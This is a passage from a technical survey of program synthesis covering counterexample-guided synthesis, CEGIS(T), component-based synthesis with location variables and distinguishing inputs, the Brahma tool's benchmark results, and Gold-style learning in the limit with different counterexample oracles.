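| if $x \le y$ then $y$ else $x$ | none |

The learner generated about 200 expressions but sent only five to the verifier, because it could reject the others on the examples it already had. It saved more work by keeping only one of any group of expressions that agree on all the examples. After the first counterexample, $y$ and 1 both give 1, so the learner needs only one of them to build larger expressions. They differ on the second counterexample, which is why the learner starts again from the smallest expressions each time it gets a new example.

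The same four examples show that some grammars contain no solution. Suppose the grammar allows only linear expressions of the form $ax + by + c$. The maximum at (0, 0) requires $c = 0$, (1, 0) then requires $a = 1$, and (0, 1) requires $b = 1$. The only candidate left is $x + y$, which gives 2 at (1, 1), where the maximum is 1. *Semantics-Guided Synthesis* (2020) notes that CEGIS can often prove from finitely many examples that a problem has no solution.

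Alur and colleagues compared three kinds of learner, giving each five minutes per problem. An enumerative learner worked as above, and a symbolic learner gave an SMT solver a formula describing all programs up to a certain size. The third learner made random changes to an expression. It always accepted a change that didn't increase the number of failed examples, and it had a probability of $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%, of accepting a change that added one failure. The enumerative learner was faster than the random one on all but two benchmarks. The symbolic learner finished 28 of 57 bit-manipulation problems. All three learners were early prototypes, and the Sketch system, which has a more carefully tuned symbolic solver, finished 46 of the 57. Sketch also found a function that searches a sorted list of seven elements, while none of the prototypes managed more than four.

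### Symbolic solvers in 2025 and 2026

CVC4 won four of the five tracks in the last SyGuS competition, held in 2019. Its successor, cvc5, narrowly lost to GPT-5 on Egolf and colleagues' 148 SyGuS problems. According to *Oriented Metrics for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (Meyer and Tepe, 2025), most of the successful solvers are still enumerative and build larger expressions from smaller ones. Meyer and Tepe's solver, Merlin, discards expressions that are too far from the required output. For example, if the only operation is joining strings, a string longer than the output can never help to build it. Merlin was 27 times faster than DryadSynth, the best previous solver for problems about bit strings.

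Merlin gains this speed at the risk of discarding an expression that the solution needs. Users can reduce the risk by increasing the permitted distance, but the search then takes longer. With such a learner, a failed search no longer proves that the class contains no correct program, though any program the verifier accepts is still correct.

Results on newer problems are less impressive. *Synthesis Benchmarks for Automated Reasoning* (2025) tested three tools on 290 problems, with a one-minute limit per problem. Synthesiz3 solved 90, cvc5 80 and the theorem prover Vampire 73. Together they solved 140, so their strengths differ considerably. The recursive problems were the hardest. Of these 110 problems, Vampire solved 17, cvc5 solved 3 and Synthesiz3 solved none. A longer time limit might raise these numbers.

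### Uninformative counterexamples

The loop can be very slow when each counterexample removes only one candidate. Abate, David and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Counterexample Guided Inductive Synthesis Modulo Theories* with a function that must be negative when $x < 334455$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the learner already has the form "if $x < {?}$ then −1 else 0" and needs only the constant. It tries 0 and the verifier returns the counterexample $x = 0$, then it tries 1 and the verifier returns $x = 1$. If this continues, the learner tries 334,455 wrong constants before it reaches the right one.

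The learner needs so many guesses partly because of which counterexamples the verifier returns. If the verifier had returned $x = 334454$ for the first candidate, that single input would have ruled out every smaller constant, and the learner's next guess would have been correct. But an ordinary solver returns the first counterexample it finds.

Abate and colleagues' solution, CEGIS(T), lets a solver for the relevant theory, such as linear arithmetic, return more than a single point. When a candidate fails, the procedure replaces its constants with variables $v$ to get a *skeleton*. It then asks whether any constants would make the skeleton correct:

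$$\exists v \;\, \forall x \;\, \sigma(P^*[v], x)$$

This question again has both quantifiers, but the unknowns are now a few numbers instead of a whole program. If suitable constants exist, the problem is solved. If not, the learner receives a constraint that excludes the skeleton for every choice of constants.

In the example, the first candidate is $f(x) = 0$, whose skeleton is a single constant. No constant is both negative for small $x$ and 0 for large $x$, so the constraint rules out all constant functions at once. The next candidate is "if $x < 100$ then −3 else 1". The constants 100 and 1 are wrong, but the skeleton is right, so the theory solver replaces the constants with 334455, −1 and 0, and the search ends after two candidates.

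These constraints concern the program's text, but Polgreen and colleagues allow oracles to restrict only its behaviour, so their framework can only approximate CEGIS(T). When a skeleton has no solution, their version uses an ordinary counterexample instead.

Unusual constants are common in *loop invariants*, which verifiers need for programs with loops. If a loop counts from 0 while $x \le 100000$, the invariant $x < 100002$ proves that $x$ is below 100005 when the loop ends. Two leading solvers of the time, CVC4 and EUSolver, failed to find an invariant for this program in an hour. On 80 problems without grammars, the better version of CEGIS(T) solved 56 within ten minutes each, compared with 35 for ordinary CEGIS and 30 for CVC4. Most of the gain over ordinary CEGIS came from invariants, where CEGIS(T) solved 33 of 48 problems and ordinary CEGIS solved 16. CVC4 was better at long programs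 with many comparisons, solving all seven while CEGIS(T) solved three.

*Synthesising Programs with Non-trivial Constants* (Abate et al., 2023) later built the method into CVC4. CVC4 normally skips $x + 0$ as a duplicate of $x$, so it might never consider the skeleton $x + {?}$. The modified version therefore generates skeletons directly. It solved 1,328 of 2,296 problems, fewer than the 1,378 solved by standard CVC4, because the extra reasoning wastes time when a solution needs no large constants. But it solved 24 problems that neither of the other two configurations could, so it is most useful alongside the ordinary loop.

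### Infinite classes

With infinitely many candidates, the loop may never end. Alur and colleagues give a specification that requires $f(x, y) = f(y, x)$ and $f(x, y) \ge x$, and note that no linear expression satisfies it. CEGIS can't establish this from examples, because any finite set of examples has a largest value of $x$, and a constant function at least that large fits them all. The verifier refutes the constant $K$ with $x = K + 1$, the learner chooses a larger constant, and the cycle repeats forever.

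If the class contains a correct program, the learner can avoid searching forever by listing the candidates in a fixed order and always proposing the first one that fits the examples so far. Only finitely many candidates come before the correct program, and each can fail only once. This assumes that the learner can compute its next candidate and that the verifier always answers. Jha and Seshia show that for infinite classes, the kind of counterexample can also determine which programs the loop can learn.

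### Costly and undecidable verification

Synthesis can be slow even with few iterations if a single verification is hard. In one of Solar-Lezama and colleagues' benchmarks, the task is to find the quotient of two polynomials. Verification took a total of 0.09 seconds for 5-bit numbers, 1.6 seconds for 10-bit numbers, and 98 seconds for 15-bit numbers. The learner never took more than a second, and the 15-bit run had only four iterations. Better examples would hardly have helped, because multiplication is difficult for SAT solvers.

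For some systems, no algorithm can answer every correctness query. Seshia's example is a system that combines discrete steps with continuous motion under nonlinear equations, as embedded controllers often do. The verifier may run forever on a correct candidate. A designer can set a time limit, but a timeout neither proves the candidate correct nor provides a counterexample to learn from. Replacing the verifier with a simulator lets the loop continue, but the final program will only have passed tests. To get a proof, the designer can limit the candidates to programs the verifier can handle, or have the learner also search for a certificate that makes the proof easier to check.

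## Building programs from components with distinguishing inputs

In *component-based synthesis*, the user supplies a *library* of operations, such as addition, bitwise AND and comparison, and the synthesizer works out how to connect them. The user doesn't need to know roughly what the program looks like, as they would to write a sketch. One version also works without the specification that a verifier requires, and learns about the target program only by choosing inputs and getting the right outputs from an oracle.

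The programs have no loops, and each line applies one component to values that already exist. Programs can branch if the library includes an if-then-else operation. Padhye and Aldrich (2021), in *Oracle Guided Program Synthesis*, list what the synthesizer has to choose: the order of the components, the values passed to each one, and the value to return. The method below always returns the value of the last line, which settles the third choice.

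Every component in the library must occur exactly once in the program, but an unnecessary component can go on a line whose result is unused, and a later pass deletes such lines. If the program may need two additions, the user puts two copies of addition in the library.

The number of programs is finite but grows very quickly with the number of components. With $N$ different two-input components and one program input, there are $N!$ orders, and the component on line $k$ can take each of its two inputs from $k$ places. This gives $(N!)^3$ programs, which is 8 for two components, about 1.7 million for five and about $5 \times 10^{19}$ for ten.

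### Encoding the connections as integers

In *Synthesis of Loop-free Programs*, Gulwani, Jha and colleagues (2011) describe all these programs with a single formula instead of listing them. They number the places a value can come from, starting with the program's inputs at 0 and continuing with its lines. Every input and output of every component then gets an integer *location variable*, which is the component's line number for an output and the number of the place that supplies the value for an input.

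Their running example is the task from the previous section, clearing the rightmost 1 of a number $x$, with the library {subtract one, bitwise AND}. Subtract one has input $a$ and output $p$, and AND has inputs $b$ and $c$ and output $q$. The program input $x$ is place 0, and the two lines are places 1 and 2. The five location variables are $\ell_a, \ell_p, \ell_b, \ell_c$ and $\ell_q$.

Most choices of integers don't describe a program, so the formula includes *well-formedness constraints*:

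- Inputs come from places 0 to 2, and components stand on lines 1 and 2.
- Each line has only one component: $\ell_p \neq \ell_q$.
- Every value is defined before it is used: $\ell_a < \ell_p$, $\ell_b < \ell_q$ and $\ell_c < \ell_q$.

The first constraint alone permits $2^2 \times 3^3 = 108$ assignments. Only six satisfy all three, and each corresponds to one program:

| Line 1 | Line 2 | $\ell_a$ | $\ell_p$ | $\ell_b$ | $\ell_c$ | $\ell_q$ | Returns |
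|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q = x$ AND $x$ | $p = q - 1$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $x - 1$ |
| $q = x$ AND $x$ | $p = x - 1$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $x - 1$ |
| $p = x - 1$ | $q = x$ AND $x$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | $x$ |
| $p = x - 1$ | $q = p$ AND $p$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | $x - 1$ |
| $p = x - 1$ | $q = p$ AND $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | $x$ AND $(x-1)$ |
| $p = x - 1$ | $q = x$ AND $p$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | $x$ AND $(x-1)$ |

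The location variables determine the program's text. To determine what it computes, the formula also needs *data-flow constraints*. For any two variables $u$ and $v$ among the component inputs and outputs, the program input and the program output,

$$\ell_u = \ell_v \;\Rightarrow\; u = v.$$

In the last program of the table, $\ell_c = \ell_p = 1$, so $c$ must equal $p$. The inputs $a$ and $b$ must equal $x$, because all three have location 0. The components add the constraints $p = a - 1$ and $q = b$ AND $c$. For $x = 0110$, these constraints give $p = 0101$ and $q = 0100$, which is the correct output.

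The data-flow constraints compare every pair of variables, so their number grows with the square of the number of components. In the example, seven variables form 21 pairs. Gulwani and colleagues show that the whole formula has size $O(s + N^2)$, where $s$ is the combined size of the specification and the library. The formula for ten components is short, while a list of the programs would have more than $10^{19}$ entries. A short formula can still be very hard to solve, so the bound on its size doesn't limit how long the solver will take.

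### Synthesis with only an input-output oracle

*Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) uses this kind of encoding without a specification. The oracle returns the correct output for any input the learner chooses. It can be a person or an existing program that runs but is too obscure to analyse.

Individual outputs are often much easier to get than a specification. *Towards Automated System Synthesis Using SCIDUCTION* (Jha, 2011) gives the example of clearing the rightmost unbroken run of 1s in a binary number, so that 0110 becomes 0000 and 0101 becomes 0100. Most people could quickly work out the output for a particular number, but Jha's formal specification needs nested quantifiers over bit positions, which makes it hard to write and hard for a solver to check.

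Let $L$ stand for a choice of all the location variables, and let $\varphi(L, x, z)$ be the formula for "$L$ is a well-formed program that returns $z$ on input $x$". The procedure is as follows:

1. Query the oracle on any input and record the example $(x_1, z_1)$.
2. Ask the solver for a program $L$ that fits all examples so far. If there is none, report that the library is insufficient.
3. Ask the solver for a second program $L'$ that also fits all the examples, together with an input $x$ on which $L$ and $L'$ give different outputs.
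4. If there is no such pair, stop and output $L$. Otherwise query the oracle on $x$, add the new example and go back to step 2.

The input found in step 3 is a *distinguishing input*, and the solver finds it by satisfying the formula

$$\exists L', x, z, z' \;\; \bigwedge_i \varphi(L', x_i, z_i) \,\wedge\, \varphi(L, x, z) \,\wedge\, \varphi(L', x, z') \,\wedge\, z \neq z'.$$

Neither step 2 nor step 3 contains a "for all", so an ordinary SMT solver can handle both directly. The oracle's answer must contradict at least one of the two programs, so each distinguishing input removes at least one behaviour. That input is also new, because both programs match the oracle's outputs on the earlier ones. The procedure therefore terminates if there are finitely many inputs.

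The six programs in the example have only three behaviours:

| Behaviour | Programs | On 0000 | On 0001 | On 0110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x - 1$ | 3 | 1111 | 0000 | 0101 |
| $x$ | 1 | 0000 | 0001 | 0110 |
| $x$ AND $(x-1)$ | 2 | 0000 | 0000 | 0100 |

Suppose the first input is 0000. The oracle returns 0000, which rules out $x - 1$. The learner may now propose $x$. The solver then finds that $x$ AND $(x-1)$ also fits this example but differs from $x$ on 0001. The oracle returns 0000 for 0001, which rules out $x$. Two programs remain, but they give the same output on every input, so the solver finds no distinguishing input and the procedure stops.

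If the first input is 0110, the oracle returns 0100, and that single example is enough. One example is also enough if the first input is any other even number except 0. Each of the other nine of the 16 possible first inputs leaves two possible behaviours, and one more query decides between them.

Jha's run on the harder task, clearing a whole run of 1s, took seven examples. The first was 01011, for which the answer is 01000, and the first candidate was $(x+1)$ AND $(x-1)$. The solver found that $(x+1)$ AND $x$ fits too and that the two differ on 00000. The answer, 00000, eliminated the first candidate. The program $(x+1)$ AND $x$ then survived two more queries, on 00101 and 01111, before 00110 ruled it out. After two further examples only one behaviour was left, that of

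$$(((x - 1) \text{ OR } x) + 1) \text{ AND } x.$$

Subtracting 1 and applying OR fills the zeros to the right of the rightmost 1. Adding 1 then carries through the whole run and clears it, and the final AND removes the bit that the carry set.

### Sciduction and conditional soundness

When the procedure stops, only one behaviour from the library fits the examples, but many functions outside the library fit them too. In the run that used 0000 and 0001, the other 14 inputs were never tested, so $16^{14}$ functions on 4-bit numbers agree with both examples. The library excludes all but one of these, so the final answer is only as reliable as the assumption that the target is among the library's programs.

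This is the structure hypothesis from the previous section, which Seshia also defines formally. Let $\mathcal{C}_S$ be the class of all programs that might be acceptable in principle, $\mathcal{C}_H$ the smaller class that the synthesizer searches, and $\Phi$ the specification. The structure hypothesis $H$ is *valid* if

$$(\exists P \in \mathcal{C}_S \;\; P \text{ satisfies } \Phi) \;\Rightarrow\; (\exists P \in \mathcal{C}_H \;\; P \text{ satisfies } \Phi).$$

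$\Phi$ can be an ideal specification that nobody has written down, the one the user would give if they could. Seshia then requires the procedure to have *conditional soundness*, meaning that it is sound if the structure hypothesis is valid.

When synthesis uses distinguishing inputs, any program it outputs is correct, provided that the class contains a correct program, the oracle's answers are always correct, and the library's formulas describe the components accurately. As in CEGIS, no example removes a correct program. The procedure outputs a program only when all the remaining programs agree on every input, so the output agrees with a correct program on every input.

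Seshia calls the general approach *sciduction*, short for "structure-constrained induction and deduction". It combines a structure hypothesis, an inductive engine that generalizes from examples, and a deductive engine that must solve an easier problem than the original one. Here the structure hypothesis is the library, the inductive engine is the learner, and the deductive engine is the SMT solver. Sketching also fits, with the partial program as its structure hypothesis.

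Users can justify the hypothesis better in some applications than in others. One of Seshia's examples is deciding when a controller should switch between modes, such as the gears of a car. The hypothesis is that the safe switching conditions form boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. A user can prove this if each quantity only rises or only falls within a mode and the controller records values with finite precision.

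Another example is GameTime, a tool that predicts a program's running time from measurements of a few of its execution paths. It assumes, among other things, that the average disturbance from the hardware stays within a limit. Even if this is true, its answer is correct only with high probability. In a test on a StrongARM processor, GameTime measured nine of a program's 256 paths and correctly predicted the whole distribution of running times. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the assumption holds for other programs or processors.

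For component libraries, the hypothesis usually depends on the user's judgment about which operations the task needs.

### When the library is insufficient

Suppose the target isolates the rightmost 1 of a 4-bit number, so that 0110 becomes 0010. The usual solution is $x$ AND $-x$, but the library is still {subtract one, AND}. None of its three behaviours is correct, so the structure hypothesis is invalid. What happens next depends on the first input:

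- **First input 0110.** The oracle returns 0010. The three behaviours give 0101, 0110 and 0100, so no program fits, and the procedure correctly reports that the library is insufficient.
- **First input 0001.** The oracle returns 0001. Only the program that returns $x$ fits, and the solver finds no alternative. The procedure stops after one example and outputs this program, which is wrong on 0110.

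Of the 16 possible first inputs, 11 lead to the correct report. Four (0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000) lead to the wrong program, because a number with a single 1 doesn't change when that 1 is isolated. After 0000, two behaviours still fit, and the outcome depends on which distinguishing input the solver picks.

With a specification and a sound verifier, the loop could not end with the wrong program. The verifier would refute "return $x$" with an input such as 0110, the learner would find no other candidate, and the loop would report failure, although a correct program exists outside the library. A false structure hypothesis therefore makes synthesis incomplete but not unsound when the verifier is sound, whereas it can make synthesis both incomplete and unsound when only an input-output oracle is available.

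As a compromise, Jha offers a *validation oracle*, which the procedure queries only once, at the end, to judge the whole program. If the oracle rejects the program, the library must be insufficient, because no other behaviour fits the examples. With this check, the result is sound whether or not the structure hypothesis is valid. But the user has to be able to check a complete program, which may be what they were trying to avoid, though one check takes less work than a check in every iteration.

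Jha argues that the final check is often unnecessary in practice. In the thesis, a standard library was insufficient for 13 of 22 bit-manipulation tasks. The tool reported this in under 20 seconds for 12 of them and in 187 seconds for the other. It did so because no program fitted the examples, not because a validation oracle had rejected one. Jha concludes that users without a validation oracle can treat the last remaining program as correct "for all practical purposes".

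This seems too strong as a general rule. Reducing a large library to one behaviour usually takes several queries, and each query is another chance to expose a mismatch. The two-component example shows that a small library may offer only one such chance. Gulwani and colleagues also warn that replacing the specification with an oracle can make synthesis unsound.

### Brahma with a specification

Gulwani and colleagues use the location variables together with a specification and a verifier, in a tool called Brahma. Let $T$ stand for all the component inputs and outputs, and let $\sigma(x, z)$ mean that $z$ is a correct output for $x$. The formula to solve is

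$$\exists L \;\forall x, z, T \;\; \text{wellformed}(L) \wedge \bigl(\text{library}(T) \wedge \text{dataflow}(L, x, z, T) \Rightarrow \sigma(x, z)\bigr).$$

The formula has the "there is, for all" form of the previous section, so Brahma solves it with counterexamples. The intermediate values $T$ come under the "for all", but a counterexample must not include them. Suppose the verifier refutes the program "$p = x - 1$, $q = p$ AND $p$" with $x = 0110$, and the learner also records that AND received 0101 twice. The next candidate might be "$q = x$ AND $x$", in which AND receives 0110 twice. The recorded values can't occur in this program on that input, so the left side of the implication is false and the candidate passes, although its output is wrong. Brahma therefore records only the program input, and the solver recomputes the intermediate values for each candidate.

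The tests used 25 tasks from *Hacker's Delight*, a book of bit-manipulation tricks, on 32-bit numbers. Brahma solved all of them, in between 1.0 and 2,778.7 seconds. The comparison tools were Sketch and AHA, which is a *superoptimizer*, a program that searches for the shortest equivalent code by listing instruction sequences. With a limit of one hour per task, Sketch timed out on 9 tasks and AHA on 12. These are six of the 25 tasks:

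| Task | Lines | Brahma's iterations | Brahma (s) | Sketch (s) | AHA (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the rightmost 1 | 2 | 2 | 3.2 | 69.8 | 0.1 |
| Test whether two numbers have equally many leading zeros | 3 | 14 | 76.1 | timeout | 10.4 |
| Maximum of two integers | 4 | 5 | 62.3 | 820.8 | timeout |
| Count the 1s | 10 | 8 | 1,668.0 | timeout | timeout |
| Round up to a power of 2 | 12 | 9 | 224.9 | timeout | timeout |
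| Upper half of a product | 16 | 11 | 2,778.7 | timeout | timeout |

AHA was faster on most of the very short programs, where listing every possible program takes little time. It finished only one task that needed four or more lines. Its candidates also require a separate proof, because it tests them on only some inputs.

Sketch is built to fill holes in a partial program, so these tasks put it at a disadvantage, though Gulwani and colleagues asked its developers how best to express the problem. Verification took the two tools similar amounts of time, which suggests that Brahma was faster at searching for candidates. Gulwani and colleagues tested this by adding unnecessary components to the library for clearing the rightmost 1. As the library grew from two components to seven, Brahma's constraints became about 4 times larger and Sketch's about 242 times larger. Brahma's time rose from 0.11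 to 0.33 seconds, and Sketch's from 0.27 to 165 seconds.

Brahma's standard library of 12 components was enough for the first 17 tasks, but the user had to suggest additions for the other eight, which were also the longest. One of these tasks, finding the next larger number with the same number of 1s, uses division, which many programmers wouldn't think of including. The user didn't always have to know the constants, because a special component that outputs an unknown number lets the solver find masks such as 0xFFFF.

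A user can also start with a small library and add components until synthesis succeeds. This is practical only if synthesis fails quickly when the library is insufficient, which Brahma reported in under 100 seconds on almost all tasks. All the programs it found were as short as possible, but the method doesn't guarantee this. To make sure every component is needed, the user can remove components one at a time and check whether a solution still exists.

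### Results without a specification

Jha and colleagues applied the oracle-only method to *deobfuscation*, the recovery of readable code from a program deliberately made hard to understand. Analysts face this problem when they examine malicious software. The obfuscated program can still be run, so it serves as the oracle. Seshia points out that the number of queries then depends on what the program computes, not on how complicated its text is.

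One obfuscated program swaps two network addresses through nested conditions, and the synthesizer reduced it to three exclusive-or operations. Another multiplies a number $y$ by 45 in a loop controlled by several flags. The recovered version has four lines, which shift $y$ left by two places to get $4y$, add $y$ to get $5y$, shift that left by three places to get $40y$, and add $5y$ to get $45y$.

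Seshia reports that both programs took less than half a second. Jha's thesis gives longer times, 1.38 seconds and three iterations for the swap, and 5.28 seconds and two iterations for the multiplication.

To measure how much the distinguishing inputs contribute, the thesis also compares them with random inputs. A third method combines the two: it chooses its first four inputs at random except for the last two bits, which run through 00, 01, 10 and 11, and then switches to distinguishing inputs. The low bits matter most in many of these tasks because an input bit never affects the output bits to its right under addition, subtraction or bitwise operations.

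| Task | Distinguishing inputs (s) | Random inputs (s) | Mixture (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two addresses | 1.38 | 24.28 | 12.12 |
| Multiply by 45 | 5.28 | 11.96 | 2.94 |
| Select one of four text strings | 0.50 | over an hour | 0.86 |
| Round up to a power of 2 | 1,108 | over an hour | 186 |

The text-string task, modelled on the MyDoom worm, shows most clearly why random inputs can fail. The program returns a different string for each of the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, and nothing for any other 32-bit number. A random input has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being one of these four. Distinguishing inputs covered all five cases in five iterations.

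But finding a distinguishing input takes time. For rounding up to a power of 2, the mixture was about six times faster than using the solver for every input, because it uses the solver only when inputs that are quicker to find no longer separate the candidates. Seshia attributes the small number of queries to a low *teaching dimension*, the number of well-chosen examples needed to single out any member of a class.

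### Later component-based synthesizers

Component-based synthesis is used today to find the rules compilers need for translating their internal instructions into those of a particular processor. Buchwald and colleagues earlier took a single processor instruction as the specification and built an equivalent program from the compiler's instructions. *Efficiently Synthesizing Lowest Cost Rewrite Rules for Instruction Selection* (Daly, Melchert and colleagues, 2024) removes the restriction to one processor instruction. It uses two libraries and two sets of location variables, and the solver searches for both programs together, requiring them to agree on every input.

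Daly and colleagues want every useful rule, not just one, so redundancy in the encoding becomes a serious problem. Even the six programs for {subtract one, AND} had only three behaviours. A small processor specialized in linear algebra, with up to three compiler instructions and two processor instructions per rule, had 349,179 solutions, of which 99.5% either duplicated another rule or could be built from smaller ones. Daly and colleagues added constraints that exclude such solutions in advance, which reduced the solving time by a factor of more than 768. Also excluding rules with a higher cost than necessary raised the factor to more than 4,004. Both numbers are lower bounds, since the version without these constraints hadn't finished after 70 hours. Including the time outside the solver, the factors were more than 81 and more than 171.

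The tests used 4-bit instructions and a limit of 12 seconds per synthesis call. An independent check confirmed every rule, but a rule proven for 4-bit numbers may not hold for 32-bit numbers. Daly and colleagues expect that modern instruction sets may require further optimizations.

*SEPE-SQED* (2024) uses location variables to find errors in processors. For an instruction such as subtraction, it synthesizes a sequence of other instructions that should have the same effect. It doesn't need every such sequence, so it can stop much earlier than a compiler tool that collects all the rules.

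The original tasks are still used as benchmarks, though many newer solvers search grammars instead of connecting components from a fixed library. Meyer and Tepe tested Merlin on 549 bit-vector tasks, 49 from *Hacker's Delight* and 500 from deobfuscation. According to *Inductive Program Synthesis via Iterative Forward-Backward Abstract Interpretation* (2023), the best approach to deobfuscation is still to treat the obfuscated program as a black box and synthesize from its inputs and outputs. The paper's benchmarks supply a fixed sample of examples, however, so the solver can't choose further inputs to rule out other programs that fit the sample.

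Proving that no program exists requires a more general argument for a grammar that generates infinitely many programs than for a finite library. *Automating Unrealizability Logic* (2024) constructs such proofs automatically. One of its problems is to build exclusive-or from AND and OR alone. A single example shows that this is impossible, because any combination of ANDs and ORs returns all 1s when both inputs are all 1s, while exclusive-or returns 0. The tests include eight bit-vector problems with no solution. Three further problems are harder because no finite set of examples can show that they have no solution.

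## Convergence when there are infinitely many candidates

A component library gives the learner finitely many programs, so the learner eventually runs out of wrong ones to try. An infinite class gives no such assurance, so researchers often require only that the learner eventually settle on a correct program after changing its guess finitely many times. Gold introduced this standard in 1967, partly to study how children could learn a language from hearing it.

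Number all possible behaviours 0, 1, 2 and so on, so that each program corresponds to a set of natural numbers. The target is one such set, $L$. The learner receives an endless stream of positive examples, which contains every member of $L$ and nothing else. The examples can come in any order, and the stream can repeat them or pause. If $G_n$ is the learner's guess after $n$ steps, *convergence in the limit* means that

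$$\exists k \;\, \forall n \ge k \;\, G_n = L.$$

The learner *identifies* a class of sets if it converges to every member of the class, on every possible stream for that member.

For example, let the class consist of the initial segments $S_i = \{0, 1, \dots, i\}$. The learner can guess the segment that ends with the largest number seen so far. If the target is $S_5$ and the stream begins 2, 0, 5, the learner guesses $S_2$, $S_2$ and then $S_5$, and no later example changes that guess.

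### Positive examples alone

Adding the set $\mathbb{N}$ of all natural numbers to this class makes the class impossible to identify from positive examples. Suppose some learner could do it. If we show it 0 repeatedly, it must eventually guess $S_0$, because 0, 0, 0, … is a stream for $S_0$. Once it does, we show it 1 until it guesses $S_1$, then 2 until it guesses $S_2$, and so on. The resulting stream contains every natural number, so it is a stream for $\mathbb{N}$, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often.

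A positive example can never show that a guess is too large. Gold's argument applies to any class that contains all the finite sets and at least one infinite set. The regular, context-free and context-sensitive languages each form such a class, so no learner can identify them from positive examples alone. L\* can learn the regular languages because its queries also give it negative information.

The task is much easier when the stream labels every number as inside or outside the target. Suppose the class is an *indexed family*, a list $L_0, L_1, L_2, \dots$ with one algorithm that decides for any $i$ and $x$ whether $x$ is in $L_i$. The learner then converges if it searches the list in order, as in counterexample-guided synthesis, and always guesses the first set that agrees with all the labels so far.

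In 1980 Angluin worked out exactly which indexed families a learner can identify from positive examples alone. Each set $L_i$ needs a *tell-tale*, a finite subset $T_i$ such that no set $L_j$ in the family satisfies

$$T_i \subseteq L_j \subsetneq L_i.$$

There must also be one algorithm that lists the members of $T_i$ for any given $i$, though it doesn't have to indicate when the list is complete. Once the learner has seen all of $T_i$, it can safely guess $L_i$, because no proper subset of $L_i$ in the family contains those examples. The segment $S_i$ has the tell-tale $\{i\}$, since every segment that contains $i$ contains all of $S_i$. But if the family also includes $\mathbb{N}$, $\mathbb{N}$ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers with largest member $m$ is contained in $S_m$, which is a proper subset of $\mathbb{N}$.

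### Four kinds of counterexample

Counterexamples can correct guesses that are too large. At each step in Jha and Seshia's model of counterexample-guided synthesis, the learner receives a positive example and the verifier's response to its current guess $G$. The verifier looks for a number that is in $G$ but not in $L$, so only the positive examples can show that $G$ leaves out numbers in $L$.

Jha and Seshia compare four oracles, which differ in the counterexamples they return. A number's size here represents the size of a behaviour, such as the length of an execution.

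| Counterexamples | The oracle returns | Practical model |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | any member of $G$ outside $L$ | an ordinary verifier |
| Minimal | the smallest such member | a verifier that produces short errors for debugging |
| Constant-bounded | such a member below a fixed constant $B$, or nothing | a model checker that explores a fixed number of steps |
| Positive-bounded | such a member smaller than some positive example so far, or nothing | simulation up to the length of known correct runs |

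They also distinguish learners with unbounded memory, which can use the whole history, from learners with finite memory, which compute each guess from the previous guess, the latest example and the latest response. A finite-memory learner can also store additional information, but it can converge only if this store eventually stops growing.

One oracle is more powerful than another if it allows learners to identify more classes. Jha and Seshia report these results:

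| Comparison | Unbounded memory | Finite memory |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal and arbitrary | equally powerful | equally powerful |
| Constant-bounded and arbitrary | constant-bounded weaker | constant-bounded weaker |
| Positive-bounded and arbitrary | positive-bounded weaker | neither includes the other |
| Constant-bounded and positive-bounded | neither includes the other | neither includes the other |

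The third entry for finite memory is the most surprising, since it means that a more restricted oracle can sometimes help more. The workshop version, Jha and Seshia (2014), *Are There Good Mistakes?*, reported that neither of these two oracles dominates the other. The 2015 version restricts this result to learners with finite memory.

### Minimal counterexamples

The argument for the first row is that a learner given any counterexample can find the minimal one by asking more queries. Suppose the target is the multiples of 3, the guess is the even numbers, and the oracle returns 10. The minimal counterexample can't be larger than 10, so the learner asks about the sets $\{0\}$, $\{2\}$, $\{4\}$ and so on. The oracle accepts $\{0\}$ but refutes $\{2\}$, so 2 is the minimal counterexample.

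Jha and Seshia's formula for this search tests every number up to 10, not just members of the guess. In the example it would return 1, which isn't a counterexample to the even numbers, but this error is easy to correct. Jha and Seshia also suggest a binary search, which works if the learner asks about the part of the guess up to some number $j$ instead of about single numbers.

Positive examples keep arriving during the search, and a learner with finite memory must not lose them. In *Iterative Learning from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples*, Jain and Kinber (2006) deal with this in a proof where one learner imitates another that relies on minimal counterexamples. The imitating learner stores the examples it hasn't yet processed and the minimal counterexamples it has found. Once the imitated learner settles on a guess, no new searches are needed and the backlog disappears.

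The proof uses only the fact that a counterexample exists, so an oracle that answers "yes" or "no" would be equally powerful. This doesn't contradict Angluin's result that learning automata without counterexamples can take exponentially many queries, because convergence in the limit allows any number of queries.

Minimal counterexamples can still save time. Jain and Kinber (2007), in *Negative Data in Learning Languages*, note that a learner with minimal counterexamples has to change its guess only once when the candidates are the segments together with $\mathbb{N}$. The learner first guesses $\mathbb{N}$, and if the target is $S_i$, the oracle returns $i + 1$, which reveals the target. With arbitrary counterexamples, the oracle might return a million for $S_5$, and no fixed number of changes is enough for every target.

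Both proofs rely on queries about sets that may not belong to the class, such as $\{2\}$, which is not an initial segment. Jha and Seshia define the oracle only for members of the class, so their proof uses queries that their definition doesn't permit.

With unbounded memory, the result holds even without such queries. The learner can again search the list in order, because counterexamples rule out any set that includes too much and positive examples eventually rule out any that includes too little. Arbitrary counterexamples are therefore enough to learn every indexed family, so minimal ones don't make any more families learnable.

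Requiring every guess to belong to the family matters when the learner has finite memory. Jain and Kinber construct an indexed family that no finite-memory learner can identify from arbitrary counterexamples under this restriction. Neither proof shows whether minimal counterexamples would help in that case.

### Testing the separating classes

Jha and Seshia use the sets $\{n : n > i\}$, for every $i$ above some constant, to argue that constant-bounded counterexamples are weaker than arbitrary ones. The bounded oracle gives the same answers for all targets with a large enough $i$, so they conclude that the learner can't tell these targets apart. But by their own definition the learner eventually sees every positive example. If it always guesses all numbers from the smallest example seen so far onwards, it is correct as soon as $i + 1$ appears. Jha and Seshia describe essentially this learner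 for arbitrary counterexamples, but it never uses a counterexample.

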